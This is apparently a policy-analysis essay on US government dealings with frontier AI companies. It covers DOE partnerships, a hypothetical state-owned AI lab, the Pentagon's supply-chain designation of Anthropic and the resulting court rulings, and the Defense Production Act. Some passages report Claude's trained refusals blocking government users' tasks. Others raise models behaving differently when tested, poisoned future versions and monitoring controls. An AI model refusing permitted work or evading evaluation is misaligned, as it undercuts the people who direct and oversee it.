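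Companies own a larger share of the newer machines. The department normally buys its supercomputers. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers, Discovery and Lux*, it is buying Discovery for Oak Ridge through a competitive procurement, while Lux, announced at the same time, was the first example of what the Energy Secretary called a "commonsense approach" to partnerships. Under the new terms, which an official described in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), the department hosts the machine, the companies provide the hardware and capital, and the two sides share the computing power. Lux was live by November 2026, about a year after the announcement, as Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Discovery will not be ready until 2029. Its more advanced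 chips probably explain part of the gap, but the department does seem to have got a computer sooner by giving up some of the computing power.

The work with Anthropic is more about knowledge than hardware. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA's nuclear specialists began testing Claude in a top secret environment in April 2024 to see whether it would give out information useful to a bomb-maker. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company* recounts that NNSA and Anthropic then built a tool to flag such misuse. Neither could easily have done this alone, since the government knows which nuclear facts are dangerous and Anthropic has the model and its users.

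When Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026, Claude was available to all of Livermore and in use at Berkeley (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). A week later the Department of Energy was reviewing every Anthropic contract (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude (Buntz, *Can your lab still use Claude?*, 2026). The dispute was about military uses, not nuclear safeguards. If a company ran a whole national laboratory, both the company and the laboratory would have much more to lose from such an order.

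The department has since turned towards open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Reflection AI will supply models that the department can adapt to its own data, and will use the department's compute, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection had not released a frontier model when it signed in May. In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched its own open-models programme, starting with Genesis-Science-1.

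The division of labour on Genesis-Science-1 is close to the reverse of that in a GOCO laboratory. In *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, Arcee AI undertakes to find the compute, train the model and release it. Laboratory scientists supply material, define the tasks, design the evaluations and decide whether the results are sound. Once the weights are released, a laboratory can keep one version for years without depending on the company's servers. Anyone else can do the same, including foreign governments, so open release suits science better than weapons work.

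### Proposals for a public laboratory

Several groups want the state to do more than host and test. In 2024 Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, argued for "public AI". According to Lockwood's notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, this means publicly owned and operated cloud infrastructure, data and model development, together with utility-style regulation of private companies. ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Says US Government Should Invest in AI Research Grand Challenges* reports that MITRE has urged the government to invest in "federal frontier labs". MITRE is a non-profit that already runs federally funded research centres, so it would be an obvious candidate to run such a lab.

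The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* makes a more specific proposal, for a federally funded research and development centre under the Department of Commerce. The centre could recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. It would give Commerce technical expertise, which costs much less than training frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* proposes using the existing national laboratories instead, and giving privileged partnership tiers to American companies, especially those with secure supply chains.

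The strongest argument for state ownership is probably security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a single project to build artificial general intelligence, cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights. The laboratories also have training data that companies lack, from supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions, ageing materials and weapons effects in fine detail. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a loop in which AI helps design the simulations and the results are used to train AI further.

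Both arguments support state involvement more clearly than they support a state laboratory. A government could guard a private company's data centre and share simulation data under licence. Ownership would also give it the final say in disagreements, and whether that is desirable depends on how much one trusts that government. A state that owned the leading laboratory would also be regulating its own project, with fewer outsiders able to object.

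Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, objects that AI work might move to countries without utility-style rules. He writes that if companies need only space, power, cooling and money, several places in the world could offer them. This objection weakens the case for the regulation in Sitaraman and Pascal's plan, but it hardly applies to a public laboratory that competes with private ones without regulating them.

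### A worked design

Suppose the Department of Energy builds a large data centre, owns every model produced there, and hires an existing frontier AI company to run the centre under a management and operating contract. The company sets up a subsidiary for this, as the nuclear contractors do.

The department would set the laboratory's mission and budget and approve each large training run. Because it owned the building, it could also halt a run over the operator's objections, which a customer of a private lab cannot do. But officials could choose only among options the operator drew up. Nuclear officials have the same problem, but they have more time to decide because a new warhead takes a decade or more. A training run lasts months, and its engineers make important choices along the way.

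The weights would be harder to protect than a bomb design. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory, whereas someone who steals weights can run them on rented computers. The operator is also a risk, because its employees must handle the weights to do their jobs and its parent company would profit from a copy. Even if guards stop an engineer from leaving with a drive, she will still know which training method worked. The parent could also train its own model on the answers of the state's model, without access to the weights.

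The choice of starting point for the laboratory's model is also awkward. If the operator starts from a model it already has, its parent company will keep a model closely related to the state's and may claim rights in the new one. If it starts from scratch, taxpayers will pay for work the company has already done, and the laboratory will open behind its competitors.

The department would write the policy on what the model should refuse, and the operator would train the model to follow it. A weapons laboratory would presumably want a model that talks more freely about nuclear physics than a public chatbot does. If officials disliked the result, they could order the operator to retrain the model, a power the Pentagon never had over Claude.

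Permitted uses would be the simplest of the six questions. The operator would have no usage policy to enforce, because it would have no right to license the model. In the missile interceptor example, the state would go ahead, and employees who objected could refuse the work or resign. The contractors that run the nuclear laboratories have likewise long had no say over where warheads are aimed.

The nuclear precedent fits worst on access, because nuclear weapons have one lawful buyer and a frontier model has customers in every industry. Private labs rely on those customers, and on investors who expect more of them, to pay for the next model. If the department kept its model for government use, taxpayers would have to fund every generation alone. If it sold access, the operator would be running a competitor to its parent's product and could see both sides' plans. This would be a clear case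 of the conflicts of interest that federally funded research centres have to avoid. A university would not have this conflict, but no university has trained a frontier model. The department could forbid the subsidiary to share staff or plans with its parent, but each such rule would cut the subsidiary off from some of the expertise it was hired for.

The operator would propose a director for the department's approval and would earn a fee on top of its costs. For example, if the budget were $10 billion a year and the fee 2%, the operator would earn $200 million with almost no risk. That would be good business for an engineering firm. A frontier company, however, would be lending out researchers whose next model might be worth many times the fee, so it would be tempted to send its second-best people.

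Keeping leading AI researchers at the laboratory would be expensive. They can earn millions of dollars a year at private companies, much of it in shares, which a state laboratory could not offer. Contractors can pay more than the civil service does, but the government reimburses the salaries, so federal auditors and Congress would question paying a researcher $5 million a year.

This weakens the state's best threat, which is to replace the contractor and keep the workforce. Weapons physicists mostly stay when a new contractor arrives, partly because nobody else in the country is allowed to employ them to design warheads. AI researchers have several other possible employers, and the departing operator would be the most likely to hire them. The change at Los Alamos also took thirteen months from the request for bids to the handover. Warhead physics did not change in that time, but an AI laboratory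 that lacked direction for thirteen months would have fallen at least a generation behind. Los Alamos announced in August 2025 that it was running OpenAI's o3, three weeks after OpenAI had released o3's successor, GPT-5.

### Rivals outside the fence

The Atomic Energy Commission had no domestic competitors because the state had a monopoly on fissile material. A public AI laboratory would compete with private companies for chips, electricity and staff, and it would start a long way behind them.

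Solstice, which will be the department's largest AI supercomputer, will have 100,000 Nvidia processors, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. If each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts with its supporting equipment, the machine will draw roughly 150 to 200 megawatts. Oracle, a partner in Solstice, has a multi-gigawatt deployment of Nvidia equipment in its own cloud, according to Roach (2026) in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*. Even two gigawatts would be at least ten times Solstice's power draw, and Oracle is only one of several companies building on this scale. Universities have far less computing power. The most powerful academic machine in the country, Horizon at the University of Texas, opened to its first users in November (Yarbrough,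 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*), and researchers across the country will share it.

A gigawatt of AI data centre costs very roughly $40 billion to $50 billion to build and equip, so the $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis would buy about a tenth of one if the department spent all of it on computers and cancelled the research. Microsoft is contributing $60 million to the mission over three years, which Burt calls a drop in the bucket. Chips from AMD and Nvidia have also been in short supply, as Morgan (2026) describes in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, so to buy them in large numbers the department would have to outbid the cloud companies or use its legal powers to have its order filled first.

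At its present scale, a state laboratory could train good scientific models on data that no company has, but it could not keep up at the frontier. Congress would have to spend perhaps ten times as much to keep up, and do so again with every generation of chips. Companies could pay for the machines instead, as with Lux, but then the state would no longer own the data centre, so the arrangement would no longer be a GOCO.

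### Could officials judge the work themselves?

Owning the laboratory would give the state formal authority over nearly everything in it. Its real authority, which Aghion and Tirole define as effective control over decisions, would depend on whether officials could judge proposals without asking the operator.

The Department of Energy could check an AI contractor's work on some subjects. NNSA's specialists knew better than Anthropic which of Claude's answers would help someone build a bomb, and laboratory scientists are well placed to judge whether a simulation is right. The department also has a models team that builds tests of robustness, scientific validity and safety, according to its *Models Team Fact Sheet*. Its research consortium has groups for model evaluation, security and "AI self improvement", according to slides in the department's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026). Most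 national-laboratory staff work for contractors, so in practice the department would be relying on other contractors to do the checking.

Officials would have more trouble judging how the operator trains the model. Suppose the operator asks for $2 billion for a single run and forecasts a large gain. Officials would want to know whether a cheaper method would work as well, and whether the operator was saving its best ideas for its parent company. They could not learn either from tests on the finished model, which might also miss bad behaviour if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

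The department could keep its own small team to train small models. Developers commonly use much smaller training runs to predict how a large one will go. With 1% of the budget, $20 million in this example, a competent team could check the operator's forecast and try some alternatives, though it would miss problems that appear only at full size. The team would need perhaps a few dozen people with the same skills as the operator's staff, and they would get the same outside job offers. The think tank IFP urged the government in 2025 to expand its capacity to evaluate the security implications of models. The laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would be a reasonable place for this team.

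Officials could also ask a rival company to review the operator's plans. The rival would understand them and would certainly look for faults, but it would also see a competitor's secrets and might be happy to see the public laboratory fail. The nuclear programme solved this problem with a second state laboratory, which could criticise the first from within the same secure system. If the department did the same for AI, it would have to split a supply of chips that is already too small for one laboratory.

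## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

A defence ministry that buys AI from a private company depends on its contract and on the company's willingness to keep supplying it, because the ministry owns neither the model weights nor the laboratory. The Department of War signed its main agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 and ordered the company's products removed from its systems in March 2026. The courts are still deciding whether the department was entitled to exclude the company.

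### From contract to removal order

The July agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, was meant to spread AI through the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling at about the same time. Anthropic had a head start because the department had been using Claude Gov since March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed, among other things, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit describes lethal autonomous warfare as Claude identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack are met and launching the weapon.

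That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose, an objection that, unlike the one about reliability, would remain even if the models improved enough.

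A meeting on 4 December somewhat weakened Anthropic's case. By Michael's account, its leaders said that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy, but an officer responsible for missile defence would understandably dislike having to make such a call.

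On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy, with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic's two limits now conflicted with department-wide policy, so Michael had less room to compromise on them.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He threatened to either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access demanded, though he accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the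 company had never objected to a particular operation.

President Trump replied on social media the next afternoon, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but allowing six months for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and others began ending their use of Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders.

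The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday 3 March. Later that week, the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

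### What the other companies signed

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which allows all lawful purposes with some stated limits. OpenAI says the Pentagon may not use the model to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had accepted the any-lawful-use standard for classified work a few days earlier, without announcing any exclusions. Google reportedly followed in April. According to press accounts, its contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

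OpenAI's limit on weapons adds little to the rules that already bind the department. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike. A weapon that complied with the directive could therefore also comply with OpenAI's contract, even if Anthropic's terms ruled it out. The department can rewrite its directive, but OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, which would prevent the department from loosening the limit that way. Google's wording looks weaker because Google has no veto and so has few ways to act on a breach.

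In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He was hardly a neutral judge, and he may have underrated one part of the deal. OpenAI said it would run the model on cloud servers with its own safety filters instead of handing over a copy. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. So OpenAI may have kept more practical control than Anthropic had, even though it accepted a weaker clause. It is unclear whether OpenAI would use that control against the Pentagon, especially after what happened to Anthropic.

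### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes at once. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a defence bill Congress passed in 2010, when it feared enemies could hide malicious code in equipment the military bought on a global market. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to agencies across the government. The law blog Notice & Comment calls the 2018 act rarely used.

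| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
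| Other safeguards | Consultation with procurement officials, a risk assessment and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which may come afterwards if the need is urgent |
| What it bars | Supplying the department's national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Agency contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
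| Who reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Neither statute lets the Secretary forbid a defence contractor to use Claude in its unrelated business, and the Justice Department conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis when he purported to do so. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department also read the § 3252 designation narrowly, so that a contractor could still use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system, although the Pentagon could forbid that by other means.

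### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on 26 March, but her order left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin held that § 3252 is about covert acts such as hidden code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required safeguards. He declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

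The department's account of the danger also changed. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides when to deploy it, so there was no emergency to justify acting without notice.

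On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for airing the dispute in public. In his memorandum, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had risen. But the two limits had already been in place for two years, during which the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top secret clearance. The government's lawyers also said that Anthropic might alter its models regardless of the department's rights under the contract. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have avoided the punishment by signing.

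Lin's argument from Michael's "very close" email was probably weaker. She read the email as proof that the department did not really think Anthropic was dangerous, which is plausible. But it also suggests that the department mainly wanted the clause and would have dropped the matter after getting it, which supports the government's claim that the dispute was about a contract. The government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model is better evidence for Lin's view. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

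### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it heard the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict". The designation therefore still kept Claude out of defence contracts, while Lin's injunction protected Anthropic elsewhere.

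On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. In discussing training, Katsas drew on Anthropic's own account of Claude. He cited its built-in refusals on weapons of mass destruction and the "constitution" on which Anthropic trains it, a document of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this training gives Claude a character and values. Anthropic presents this as a safety measure, but Katsas took it as evidence that the supplier decides what the product will and won't do.

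He added that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

Both pieces of evidence look weaker in the record that Lin examined. The refusals she discussed came from the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped to resolve them. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when speaking to a software vendor, but nobody at the company tried to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Katsas's more general point, that Anthropic shapes each new model, is stronger, because the department's tests can miss things.

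The legal question was whether any of this amounts to "supply chain risk" when the company means no harm. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar bad actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, describes Katsas's answer. He read "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive. He wrote that what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that trains a model to withhold some function from its user can pose a supply chain risk under the statute even if it says so in advance.

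Katsas also rejected the free speech claim, in a passage that appears in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion harmed the company, but not that the advocacy caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department responded through 2024 and 2025 by giving it more work. The talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. The department acted only after Anthropic refused the clause, so Katsas concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

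Lin and Katsas drew opposite conclusions from almost the same timeline, because the refusal and the public row culminated in the same week. Katsas's explanation of the department's own exclusion of Claude is simpler, since Hegseth had made the clause his condition two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin's explanation fits the other measures better. A dispute over a military contract does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it to answer customer emails. Katsas was reviewing only the § 4713 exclusion, so he did not have to explain those measures.

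The judges also disagreed about notice. Katsas held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) says in its opening brief that it received the full written determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued. Lin found a breach of due process, relying partly on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese company, before labelling it a Chinese military company.

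### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act and did not reach the constitutional questions. She read the act's list of verbs together, with the legislative history, and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Her main objection, as quoted by CCIA, was that if "manipulate" just means control, then a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department thinks unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

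She seems right about where the majority's definition leads. Makers decide what most software will and won't do, and many licences restrict its use. The majority can only answer that the Secretary must still find exclusion necessary and less intrusive measures inadequate, but in national security cases those are the findings judges defer to most readily. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

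On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse writes that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. At both sides' request, another appeals court had put the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

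For now, Anthropic is excluded from the department's supply chain under § 4713. Lin's ruling protects the company from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's order to contractors, unless a higher court reverses it.

### Who should set the limits?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. It sets out the general case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that decisions about war must rest with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a supplier that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar argument in a post that WFMD reproduced, saying that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

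The Pentagon has a good case. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company can revise its usage policy whenever it likes. If four suppliers each had their own rules, an officer might have to check which model was running before giving an order. Requiring that uses be lawful is also a real constraint, because Congress can ban autonomous weapons or restrict surveillance. A company that thinks the law is too permissive can lobby like anyone else.

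Anthropic's best reply is that it was deciding what to sell, not how the country fights. It knows better than the department how its models fail, and it thought them unfit for two uses. An engine manufacturer can likewise refuse to certify an engine for a certain use without taking control of military decisions. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In secret programmes, "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers have approved, and courts have little chance to disagree, so a company that foresees abuse may reasonably not want to take part.

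These two positions are compatible as long as the department can buy elsewhere, since it can then insist on its clause and Anthropic can decline. Hegseth said he had other vendors. If every capable lab refused the same use, or if one lab were far ahead of the rest, a refusal would be much closer to the veto he complained of, and the argument from democratic control would be harder to answer.

The department had some reason to go further than cancelling its own contract. If Claude refused a task while running in a contractor's targeting software, the soldier using it would have the same problem as if the department held the licence. That supports keeping Claude out of certain systems, but not the rest of what Hegseth and Trump announced in February. The government's lawyers did not try to defend the order to contractors.

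### What a contract leaves to each side

The department chooses its suppliers and, once it has a copy of a model on its own networks, decides in practice how to use it. Hegseth still fought hard over two limits that Anthropic could not enforce. A likely reason is that people inside the system would have obeyed them. Government lawyers read contracts, and the companies that supplied Claude to the department had agreed to the usage policy and could be liable for ignoring it.

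Anthropic could withhold the next version, but the department would still have AI to use. Withholding it was also expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026, if all the government's measures took effect. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that rejects a clause can now lose its subcontracts on defence work as well as the contract it was negotiating. A lab with few commercial customers might not be able to afford that.

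An any-lawful-use clause does not limit a lab's power to retrain its models. OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed one, and they still decide what their next models will refuse. To control that, the department has to negotiate other terms, such as the right to modify the weights, or a list of tasks that each new model must perform before the department pays for it. Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which gives the government some of this control. Without such terms, every lab that trains its models to refuse certain tasks has the kind of control that Katsas described, and a Secretary who can make the other findings may choose which of these labs to exclude.

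## The Defense Production Act as a power to direct AI companies

When a supplier refuses a contract clause, the US government can sometimes compel it to comply. The main statute for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. No court has ruled on how far the Act lets the government direct an AI company, and the answer depends heavily on what the government demands.

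### What remains of the 1950 Act

The original Act had seven titles. Among other things, they let President Truman control wages, prices and consumer credit, and requisition property the military urgently needed if the government paid for it. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. Titles I, III and VII survive, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes how they work today.

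Title I lets the president compel a company to accept a government order and put it ahead of its other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as far as he thinks national defence requires.

Priority orders, known as rated orders, are routine. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The supplier must schedule a rated order ahead of unrated ones, and it passes the rating on to its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. The government pays for the order, and the supplier may not charge it more than other customers for comparable work. A customer whose own order is late because of a rated order cannot recover damages. Wilfully disobeying a rated order is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a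 $10,000 fine.

Allocation is much rarer. The government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and during the Covid-19 pandemic to redirect medical supplies. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used the power since Korea. Baker describes its broad wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

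Title III lets the president offer loans, guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production of something the military needs. The definition of military need has become loose. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". In October 2026 Trump announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included about $30.4 billion for the Act. A president could probably spend some of that on chip factories or power plants for AI, but a company can turn the money down.

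Title VII lets the president demand information from companies to administer the Act. It also lets him approve voluntary agreements among companies and keep a reserve of industry executives who have volunteered for emergency government service. Its definition of national defence covers energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military programmes, so a president could easily fit frontier AI into it.

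### From reporting to threats

President Biden applied the Act to AI in October 2023. His executive order used Title VII to require companies to report their training of the most powerful models, the results of safety tests, and who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. Until officials wrote a better definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which few if any models had then reached. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finished it, and Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

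The reporting duty gave officials no say over what a lab trained or released. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it made the government more likely to understand a project but gave it no new formal authority. Republicans still called it overreach. Rozenshtein thinks the duty now makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. Nobody challenged the order in court, so this point rests on practice rather than a ruling.

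Hegseth went much further at his February meeting with Amodei, warning that the Act would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. He presumably meant Title I, since Titles III and VII could not do that. The threat was hard to reconcile with his other one, to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because an order under the Act would imply that Claude was essential to national defence, while the designation would imply that it was too dangerous to use. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth chose the designation and did not invoke the Act.

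Whether an order would have held up depends on which of several demands he made.

### Buying the model on the government's terms

Companies must normally accept rated orders, but the Commerce Department's regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, allows some refusals. A company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, if the company does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the company makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years. The department can still direct a company to accept an order in these cases.

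Courts may also limit the Act's reach by applying the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, they expect Congress to have clearly authorised any executive power of vast economic or political importance. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

The mildest demand is for priority access to a model that the lab already sells. Agencies regularly place rated orders for software and IT services, and a lab has no grounds for refusal if the government accepts the usual terms. The major questions doctrine is no obstacle, since Congress plainly authorised these orders. If a lab has sold all 100 units of its computing capacity, a rated order for 30 leaves 70 for everyone else, and the customers who lose out cannot sue the lab. This power would matter a good deal in a war, when an agency might suddenly need far more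 capacity. It would not have helped Hegseth, who already had Claude and wanted to change the terms.

He most likely wanted the same model without its contractual limits. The government could argue that this is an existing product on different terms, since the weights and capabilities are the same. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that its usage policy is part of the service, that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without the two limits, and that a buyer who rejects them is refusing its regular terms of sale.

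The reply about regular terms is vulnerable because the government could say that Anthropic's terms were always negotiable. Anthropic had already given the department a looser policy than its commercial customers get, and it offered to loosen the policy further during the talks. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power tilts the question towards the government. That seems right, particularly as the Commerce Department can remove the ground for refusal. The major questions doctrine helps Anthropic less here than it helped the importers in the tariff case, because the Act is explicitly meant to let presidents direct companies.

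Such an order would have given the government nearly everything it wanted, because the department already had a copy of Claude and only the contract prevented the two banned uses.

### Forced retraining

If a model refuses a task because of its training, changing the contract will not help, and the government might order the lab to retrain it. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and a company may ordinarily refuse to supply an item it does not make. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that the Act can force companies to accept orders even for things they don't ordinarily make. He argues that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and did not.

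The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. The government could also point to what labs already sell. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security customers and trained it to refuse less often when handling classified material, so adjusting refusals for the government is arguably a service Anthropic already performs. A lab that had never made a special model for anyone would be harder to compel. The regulation therefore gives labs a mild incentive not to build such models, as Hart and Moore's theory would predict.

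The nearest precedents concern locked iPhones. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's phone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case, even though Apple could get into that older phone without writing new software. He concluded that the government was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer".

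The Brooklyn ruling is less helpful to a lab than it looks, because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that helps courts carry out their work and contains no power of its own to compel production. The Defense Production Act does contain such a power, so the government would start from a stronger position. Judges might still hesitate to read that power broadly enough to make a company build something it thinks dangerous.

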